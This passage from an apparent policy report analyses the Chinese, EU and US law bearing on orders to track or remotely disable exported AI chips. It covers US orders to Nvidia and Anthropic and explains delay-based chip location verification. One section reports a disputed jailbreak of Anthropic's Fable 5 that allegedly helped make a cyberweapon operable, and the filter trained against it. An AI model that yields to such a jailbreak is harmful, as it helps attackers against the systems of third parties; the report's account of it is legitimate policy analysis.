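Other Chinese laws punish a company for helping a foreign government, whether or not it hands over data. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (*中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*), passed in 2021 by the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, lets officials list anyone who directly or indirectly takes part in making or carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against China. Officials can also act against a listed person's spouse and close relatives, and against a listed company's senior managers. The sanctions include visa bans, asset freezes and bans on dealing with Chinese companies.

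Handing location data to BIS could count as helping to carry out such a measure, particularly if BIS then used the data to cut off a Chinese customer. China's March 2025 rules increased the pressure on companies to apply its countermeasures. Companies that fail to do so can lose access to government contracts, trade, data transfers and travel, according to *中国反外国制裁法の実施規定の公布について* (2025), published by CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre.

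China also has blocking rules. The Ministry of Commerce's *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021) covers foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' business with third countries, and requires those companies to report such restrictions within 30 days. The November 2026 remote-access rule fits this description fairly well, because it discourages Malaysian data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of interfering in China's trade and technology cooperation with other countries and threatened "necessary measures".

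The ministry issued its first order under the blocking rules on 2 May 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the order forbids Chinese people and companies to recognise or comply with US sanctions on five refiners accused of buying Iranian oil. No such order on chips had come to light by 5 December. Such an order would bind an American exporter's subsidiary in Shanghai, which could be warned or fined for obeying BIS.

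A newer regulation, Decree 835 of April 2026, is a greater danger to exporters. It allows China's Ministry of Justice to declare that a foreign country's measure improperly extends that country's power beyond its borders. After such a declaration, "No organization or individual may implement or assist in implementing" the measure, under article 6 of the *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026). Chinese citizens and organisations may apply for an exemption, but the text does not provide a way for foreign ones to do so.

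The ministry has used the decree twice, both times against demands for information. It objected in May to the European Union's investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and in August to the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com. According to the law firm CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the August announcement objected to making Chinese entities supply extensive information about their activities in China, without specifying which requests went too far. It did not dispute the EU's right to investigate JD.com. The ministry could make much the same objection to a BIS demand for readings from a Chinese data centre. A demand about chips in Malaysia would have a weaker connection to China, unless a Chinese company were renting them.

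China can put foreign companies that help carry out a banned measure on a new "Malicious Entity List", which exposes them to fines, frozen or confiscated assets, and bans on trade and investment. Injured Chinese companies can also sue for their losses. In *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), the law firm Debevoise thinks the decree may also reach people who lobby for such measures. On that reading, China could list a group that had campaigned for the Chip Security Act. CMS knew of no company that had been put on the list, and Debevoise points out that China has used its older lists sparingly.

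Decree 834, issued the same month, repeats existing bans on unlawfully collecting information about supply chains. An exporter that sent auditors to count servers in Shanghai might violate it, although Debevoise considers ordinary due diligence questions unlikely to be a problem. The US government is more worried, and its advisory of 30 November 2026 warned that due diligence and audits could bring penalties (Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). The advisory was a precaution, and China had not publicly punished anyone for counting AI chips.

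The exporter's staff are also at risk. Since September, China has been able to bar its citizens from leaving the country, sometimes without notice, if they break Chinese export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger security, according to the National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*. The measure, Decree 841, also lets border officials refuse entry to employees of American companies under Chinese counter-sanctions, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). A Chinese engineer might reasonably refuse to send technical files to California, even if head office asked for them.

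### European limits

Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European authorities will recognise or enforce a foreign order to disclose personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves open other lawful grounds for sending the data. The European data protection authorities said in June 2025 that a company needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data and a permitted ground for the transfer. They also addressed cases where an American parent receives the order and asks its European subsidiary for the data. As in China, a chip's location isn't personal data, but a technician's name is. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

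The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers the location readings. Article 32 requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where disclosure would conflict with EU or national law. If no international agreement applies, a provider may hand over such data only if the foreign legal system requires the demand to be specific and proportionate and allows a court to review the provider's objection and consider the interests that European law protects. A BIS subpoena about one suspected customer might meet these conditions, because an American judge would consider comity. A demand for the location of every chip in Europe would be less likely to meet them.

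Article 32 binds the operator of a German data centre that rents out computing power, but selling the servers isn't enough to bring a company under it. An exporter that hosts a monitoring service for its customers might still count as a cloud provider for that service.

The EU also has a Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996. *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites it as a precedent for China's own order. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, nearly all of which concern Cuba or Iran. The annex does not list ECRA or the EAR, so the statute does not cover a demand for location data under ordinary export control law. It could cover a demand that enforced the listed sanctions on Iran.

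| Law | Does it cover chip location data? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| China's Data Security Law, article 36 | Yes, if someone in China hands over data stored there | Up to 5 million yuan; loss of permits |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, article 41 | Only if it identifies a person | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Indirectly, if sharing it helps carry out a "discriminatory" measure | Frozen assets; trade and visa bans |
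| China's 2021 blocking rules | Only after an order naming the US measure | Warning or fine |
| China's Decree 835 | Yes, once China declares the demand improper | Fines, lawsuits, confiscation, trade bans |
| GDPR, article 48 | Only if it identifies a person | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| EU Data Act, article 32 | Yes, if a cloud provider holds it and disclosure would conflict with European law | Set by each member state |
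| EU Blocking Statute | Only for demands under listed US laws | Set by each member state; up to €500,000 in Germany |

### Orders that host governments can give

A host government can also demand the same data. Article 35 of China's Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, with fines of up to 500,000 yuan for refusing. The Shanghai subsidiary might therefore have to give its log to Chinese security officials while Article 36 forbids it from giving the same log to BIS. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 more generally requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work.

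In a war, China could order a mobilisation. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 would then let the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities, which could include a foreign company's servers. Officials could also disconnect those servers from the internet to prevent an American exporter from switching them off. This would protect chips that run until they receive a shutdown command, but chips that need regular permission to run would still stop.

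Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives the government more control over a product's design. Ministers can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. The recipient needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted files that customers in Britain and other countries stored online. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for online storage from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal.

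In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The *Financial Times* reported weeks later that Britain had issued a new notice limited to British users. The head of the US Federal Trade Commission also warned American companies that August that weakening their customers' security for a foreign government might break US consumer law. A Chinese or European official might raise a similar objection if BIS ordered an exporter to build a kill switch.

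The British power might apply to a chip designer, because the act defines telecommunications operators broadly and a company that receives readings from servers in Britain could qualify. But a notice has to support powers such as intercepting messages or interfering with equipment under a warrant. It could perhaps make an exporter keep some remote access to its customers' machines, though it would be a poor basis for ordering the exporter to disable thousands of chips.

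### Courts and ministers that took control

European governments have resisted American export orders, sometimes by taking decisions away from the American parent company. In 1965 the US Treasury told the American company Fruehauf to make its French subsidiary cancel a sale of trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and a judge appointed a temporary administrator to run the subsidiary and complete the sale. The Treasury then accepted that Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary.

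A larger dispute followed in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop American companies' foreign subsidiaries from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, an American-owned company, to deliver its compressors, and the Commerce Department cut the company off from American exports. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned firm to fulfil its contract despite the US ban. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. In both disputes the subsidiary's goods were in Europe, so a local judge or minister could make sure they left the factory, but local officials have less control over software that runs in California.

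The Netherlands took a similar step in 2025, this time against a Chinese parent. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in nearly every car, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on BIS's Entity List. On 29 September BIS announced that its restrictions would also cover companies at least half owned by listed ones. The next day the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure supplies in an emergency, to bar Nexperia from moving assets or making certain other changes for a year without his approval. The Dutch government attributed the order to governance problems and a risk of losing vital technology, not to American pressure. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and transferred control of nearly all the company's shares to an administrator.

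China replied on 4 October by banning exports of certain finished products from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees to take instructions from local managers instead of the Netherlands, and the Dutch head office stopped sending it silicon wafers. China began granting exemptions in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures against the chief executive remained in place.

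This dispute shows how an exporter could lose control of a subsidiary within days, and how quickly a government can retaliate through whatever part of the supply chain it controls, although nobody tracked or disabled a chip. China might respond to the mass disabling of AI chips with another measure in its 2026 decrees. Stan reports that Decree 842 lets the state license a protected chip design without the owner's consent in a national emergency. Chinese manufacturers would still need factories capable of making the chips, so the threat is more serious for older designs than for Nvidia's newest ones.

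### A German subsidiary receives two orders

Suppose a Californian exporter owns a subsidiary in Munich, organised as a GmbH, the usual German form of limited company. The subsidiary sold 800 chips to a data-centre operator in Frankfurt, maintains them and stores the chips' daily readings. BIS suspects that one of the operator's tenants is working for the Chinese military, and wants to know where all 800 chips are.

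BIS would probably subpoena the parent, because it can't easily enforce a demand in Munich. German law gives the shareholders of a GmbH the right to inspect its records and instruct its managers, so an American court would almost certainly find that the parent controls the readings. The parent would then tell the subsidiary to send the readings.

In most cases the subsidiary could do so lawfully. Under the GDPR, it would have to remove the technicians' names or find a legal ground for sending them. The EU Blocking Statute would not apply to an ordinary ECRA subpoena about China. The subsidiary would have to check whether it had promised to keep the readings confidential, because the operator could sue for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets. A German judge would not automatically accept an American subpoena as an excuse. If the subsidiary's monitoring service counted as a cloud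 service, it would also have to apply the Data Act's test for foreign demands. A lawyer could solve most of these problems in a few weeks by narrowing the request and notifying the customer.

Now suppose the chips have a kill switch and the president orders the exporter under IEEPA to use it. The operator owns the chips, has paid for them and has broken no German law. Section 303b of the German Criminal Code punishes computer sabotage, which includes seriously disrupting another company's data processing by unlawfully making data unusable. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in especially serious cases, such as those involving very large losses or vital services. An American order would not by itself make the act lawful in Germany, so the managers in Munich could properly refuse to send the command, even though the parent company can normally instruct them.

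The parent could send the command from California without involving Munich. German criminal law would still apply, because it treats a crime as committed wherever its result occurs. German police couldn't arrest the engineer who sent it from California, but she might have to avoid travelling to Europe. A standard American summary of foreign relations law, published in 1987, says that courts may sometimes order companies to produce records despite a foreign ban, but that a country generally may not require someone to do something in another country that is illegal there. The US government could answer that the engineer acts only in California, where sending the command is legal.

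The exporter would be safer if the operator had agreed in the sales contract to remote disabling under a US government order. Consent could defeat a charge of sabotage, but German courts might not enforce a clause in standard terms. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice struck down a bank's terms that let it remotely stop leased electric-car batteries from charging after it ended the lease. That case involved consumers, whom judges protect more than businesses. But the bank still owned the batteries, while the exporter has sold its chips.

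An order to stop maintaining the chips would be much easier to follow. Withholding an update is normally a contract matter in Germany rather than a crime, and a judge can consider an American ban as one of the facts. The result is less certain for a chip that stops working unless it receives permission each month. A prosecutor might treat the refusal to send permission as sabotage, while the exporter could argue that it had done nothing to the operator's machine and owed the operator no further service.

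The Blocking Statute could change the analysis if the order enforced listed US sanctions on Iran. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran's Bank Melli, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's German branch. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a European company may not end a contract to comply with listed sanctions unless the European Commission has authorised it. The national court may annul the cancellation, but must consider whether that would burden the company disproportionately. The ruling would make it risky for the Munich subsidiary to obey even an order to stop maintenance.

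The Frankfurt operator could also ask a German court for an urgent injunction, backed by fines, if it learned of the order in time. A location request leaves the operator weeks to apply, but a disabling command might take effect before it could do so. The operator could then sue the Munich subsidiary and try to collect damages from the subsidiary's German assets.

The German government might also put the Munich subsidiary under a trustee if losing the chips threatened hospitals or the power grid. In April 2022 it made the national network regulator trustee of Gazprom Germania, the German arm of Russia's state gas company. A trustee could order the Munich staff to keep the servers running and refuse any instruction from California. But if the parent held the only cryptographic keys for the kill switch, the trustee could only try to disconnect the chips before the parent used them.

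## Orders the US government has given technology companies

No order to disable an AI chip has become public, so the nearest precedents are cases in which the US government told technology companies to hand over data, stop a sale or cut off a service. Six cases since 2021 show how officials use export control law and the Defense Production Act.

### The 2021 request for supply data

In 2021 a chip shortage idled American car plants, and the Commerce Department wanted to know whether anyone was hoarding chips. Suppliers suspected their customers of ordering two or three times what they needed. The department had learned little from months of meetings, and many companies refused to give it their business data.

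In September 2021, the Commerce Department asked companies to fill out voluntary questionnaires within 45 days. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned the industry that she might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) or other tools against companies that didn't respond, but she did not say how the DPA would apply (Leonard, 2021, *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data*).

The threat was enough to get answers from more than 150 companies, including nearly all the large chipmakers, and the Commerce Department never issued an order that a company could challenge in court. In January 2022 the department reported that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' supply.

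However, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, said it had left out information about individual customers. The Commerce Department could study a chip shortage without that information, but an official looking for smuggled chips would need it.

### Letters that stopped Nvidia's sales to China

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", for any future export of its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes the filing to the securities regulator in which Nvidia made the order public. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, faced similar restrictions. Nvidia said it could lose up to $400 million in sales, according to *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022).

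The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) linked the order to section 744.21 of the EAR. That section lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user in China, Russia or four other countries. The firm noted that BIS rarely used such letters at the time. Although the legal ground was military use, the requirement covered every buyer in China, including civilian ones.

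Nvidia stopped the sales and did not sue. It warned investors that the order might also delay the H100's development and hinder support for existing A100 customers, because some of that work was done in China. Within a week the government authorised the development work and, until March 2023, support for American A100 customers. The order affected support for chips Nvidia had already sold, but those chips kept running. BIS turned the restriction into a public rule in October 2022.

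Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the rules. BIS stopped exports of one of these, the H20, with another letter on 9 April 2025. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that the government wanted to address the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the letter's requirement would last indefinitely. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but the final charge was $4.5 billion.

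A research group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* said that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely breaking the existing supercomputer rule. If so, the letter came too late to affect those chips, which were the clearest example of what concerned the government.

This case also ended without a lawsuit. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. Although the letter had been based on national security, the company agreed in August to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

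### The design-software letters and their reversal

In May 2025 BIS sent letters to the three companies that dominate chip-design software: Cadence and Synopsys, which are American, and Siemens, which is German. BIS now required them to have a licence to supply the software to China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, withdrew its financial forecasts, and told its staff in China to halt sales and services and stop taking new orders.

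BIS again cited the risk of military use, but the timing suggests that a trade dispute with China was another motive. US officials were angry about Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. The two governments agreed on a trade framework in June, and BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, less than six weeks after Cadence had received the first one. No court reviewed them. Siemens said it had restored its Chinese customers' full access.

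Of the cases before 2026, the ban on design software came closest to remote disabling. Vendors usually license this software for a fixed term, and customers need a new digital key to keep using it after the term ends. A long enough ban would have stopped copies already installed, much as it would stop a chip that needs regular permission from its maker.

### The Pentagon's threat to use the DPA

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

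Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

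Hegseth did not specify which DPA power he meant. Rozenshtein thought it was probably Title I. He argued that its breadth somewhat favoured the government if it only wanted Anthropic to drop the contractual limits, because it could describe that as buying an existing product on different terms. A demand to retrain the model would look much more like ordering a new product. He thought a company facing a formal order would most likely comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to block it.

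Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then chose the supply chain designation. The government did not invoke the DPA, so no court ruled on whether it could have.

On 27 August a federal judge in California found that the ban was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic for criticising the government. She saw a contradiction in treating the company as a danger days after Hegseth had proposed a law that would have treated it as essential.

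On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold a separate Pentagon exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into a model qualified even without a bad motive. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing.

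The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that, earlier in the case, the appeals court gave more weight to the concern about judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict" than to financial harm to one company. A chip exporter that asked the same court to block a disabling order during a war should expect a similar response.

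The Pentagon also argued at first that Anthropic might tamper with its models through a back door after delivery. It later backed away from this argument, and by August nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. The Pentagon had worried that a supplier could secretly control equipment it depended on, much as a foreign data centre might worry about a kill switch in its chips.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

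Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, only for selected partners that used it to defend computer systems. Both had the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. The main worry about both was their ability to find and exploit software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

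The Commerce Department extended export controls to advanced AI models through an is-informed letter, like those sent to Nvidia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers the risk that goods will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

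Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account by lawyers who represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users within hours.

The letter did not order a worldwide shutdown, and Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. A chip exporter might face the same problem if BIS told it to stop sending updates to diverted chips. If it could not tell which chips had been diverted, it might have to stop updating all the chips it had sold in the region, including those of honest customers.

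### What each side says happened

The government says it acted because of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

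In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

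After reviewing the Amazon report, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable 5 had found a flaw and written code that showed how to exploit it. Anthropic said every other model it tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests.

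It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic did not mention any earlier request to pause in its statement on the night of the order.

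Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to ask when it had first raised its concerns, whether it had tested competing models by the same standard, and what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and that it "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that kind of assessment is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, however, the center's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

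The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of the jailbreak's severity more than the government's. Anthropic named the models that could do the same thing, so outsiders could check its claim, while the government did not publish its evaluation. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company. But officials may have had classified reasons for concern, and it is unclear from Anthropic's explanation whether the company refused a reasonable request to wait.

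### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The letter's legal weakness was that users never receive the model. Sending the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) abroad would fit the usual idea of an export, but a user in Canada only sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 BIS rule, technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

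Commerce could respond that a model's answers can reveal the model. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay points out that people can also work out a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run. That is slow and difficult, and the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as releasing the source code.

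Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument for Commerce, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are controlled technology. The government could then try to justify a complete ban by arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled answers. It also used a provision about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

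The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that ECRA requires before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler later said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

Commerce probably would have lost if a court had ruled on the meaning of "export", though Rozenshtein considered the department's overall legal theory plausible. A chip exporter would have a weaker argument against a similar letter, because a server that crosses a border is plainly an export. A software update sent to a server in Malaysia also puts a copy of the software abroad, whereas an answer from an AI model does not send a copy of the model abroad.

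### How the restrictions ended

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, and let the company's foreign staff use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that talks had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

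The government had obtained promises from Anthropic that the original letter did not mention. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for future models and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company also offered officials expanded early access to its most capable models, along with computing power to test them. Anthropic had been cooperating with the government before June, so it might have made some of these commitments anyway.

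A customer, not Anthropic, challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The judge never decided whether remote use is an export.

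The letter probably influenced other companies as well. On 2 June the president had created a voluntary scheme under which companies show new models to the government before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Before the restrictions ended, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

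### How the cases compare

| Case | Authority | Demand | Company's response | Court ruling on the order or threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 chip supply data | None; threat to use the DPA | Answers to a questionnaire | Most large chipmakers answered within 45 days, some leaving out customer details | None | Commerce published totals |
| 2022 Nvidia letter | EAR, military use | Licence for A100 and H100 sales to China and Russia | Stopped at once | None | Became a public rule in October |
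| April 2025 Nvidia letter | EAR, supercomputer risk | Licence for H20 sales to China | Stopped at once | None | Licences in return for a share of revenue |
| May 2025 design-software letters | EAR, military use | Licence for sales to China | Stopped within days | None | Withdrawn in July after a trade deal |
| February 2026 Pentagon threat | DPA, never invoked | Claude without two restrictions on its use | Refused within three days | None on the DPA; two conflicting rulings on the ban | Government banned the company instead |
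| June 2026 Anthropic letter | ECRA and EAR, military intelligence | Licence for foreign access to two models | Withdrew them for everyone within hours | None; customer dropped its suit | Withdrawn after 18 days and new commitments |

The export letters worked quickly because they required companies to stop doing something. Nvidia could hold back a shipment the same day, and Anthropic could shut off a service it ran. An order to use an existing kill switch might work as quickly, but an order to design one would probably take weeks or months to carry out. Even the 2021 request for records gave companies 45 days.

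The government sent all the letters privately. The public learned of the Nvidia letters because the company had to tell its shareholders, and of the June letter because Anthropic announced it and someone gave a copy to the press. A family-owned server builder might have no duty to disclose such a letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A foreign customer could stop receiving updates for its chips without learning that the US government was responsible.

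No court has ruled on these orders, partly because ECRA makes BIS's decisions hard to challenge and partly because the companies had practical reasons not to sue. Nvidia needed BIS to approve future sales, and Anthropic could get its models back sooner by negotiating. Most of the orders also changed or ended within months, before an ordinary lawsuit could produce a final decision. The companies' decision not to sue is therefore weak evidence that the orders were lawful, and better evidence that BIS can get companies to comply for a few weeks even if its legal theory is doubtful.

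Each of these orders or threats concerned records, a future sale, or a service that the supplier still provided, so they are weak precedents for remote disabling. The A100s and H20s already in China kept working. Fable's users lost access to a model that they did not own and that ran on computers Anthropic controlled. To disable a chip in Malaysia, an exporter would have to interfere with a machine that the customer had bought and kept in its own building. None of these companies had to do that or defend doing it in a foreign court.

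The six cases also provide little evidence about orders under wartime powers. The government did not use IEEPA or any power that depends on hostilities in any of them, even though the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic continued during the fighting with Iran. Officials relied on peacetime export law or threatened to use a statute that does not require a war. Both approaches were enough to stop sales and services, so officials had little reason to test whether an emergency power could make a company do more.

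## What location data chip companies can produce

A company can stop sales within hours of an order, as Nvidia and Anthropic did, but it may be unable to report where its chips are, even if it wants to, because it often learns little about them after delivery. Its best evidence might be an old shipping record, a repair request, a same-day reading from a running chip, or a check it has just carried out. These sources differ greatly in how many chips they cover and how easily a dishonest customer can falsify them.

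### Sales papers and repair logs

An exporter could probably produce its sales and shipping papers within days. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and using these papers to trace each one from the manufacturer to the final building. They rate the method's effectiveness as low. Smugglers can forge the papers, and those from later in the supply chain belong to other companies.

Customs records have similar gaps. C4ADS, an American non-profit, searched trade data from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia's A100, H100 and AD102-series chips moving through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of the expensive shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round. C4ADS counted only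 shipments whose paperwork named the chips. The Super Micro conspirators alone allegedly sent far more than $13.4 million worth to China within a few weeks, so the trade data must miss most of the chips being shipped.

Repair logs are more recent. An exporter that replaces a faulty chip learns its serial number and where the customer wants the new one sent. But few chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the hypothetical Malaysian operator would need about 36 replacements a year for its 8,000 chips. Someone running smuggled chips would also have good reason not to ask the manufacturer for a repair.

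### Timing a signal

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and that people can fake them. The leading alternative for locating a running chip is delay-based verification, which measures how long the chip takes to answer a server at a known location, called a landmark.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical plan that builds on a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, describes the procedure. In simplified form, it works like this:

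1. The chip's owner adjusts the data centre's firewall, which would normally block the landmark's signals.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip attests to its identity by signing the number with the secret key its manufacturer built in, and sends back the signed reply.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip.
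5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the new number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. Most AI chips can't run this procedure alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server passes the messages along. Designers have to make sure that this processor can't copy or use the AI chip's key, because otherwise the landmark might time the wrong machine.

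The arithmetic is simple. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. It has to reach the chip and come back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, a signal in fibre can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark. Each additional millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. Radio and satellite links can carry signals faster than fibre, so a very cautious verifier could assume the full speed of light, which would raise the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

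The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. A busy network or an indirect route adds time and makes the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near, but a slow one shows very little about where it is. The plan suggests pinging the chip about 20 times in a row and using the fastest reply, which probably met the least traffic.

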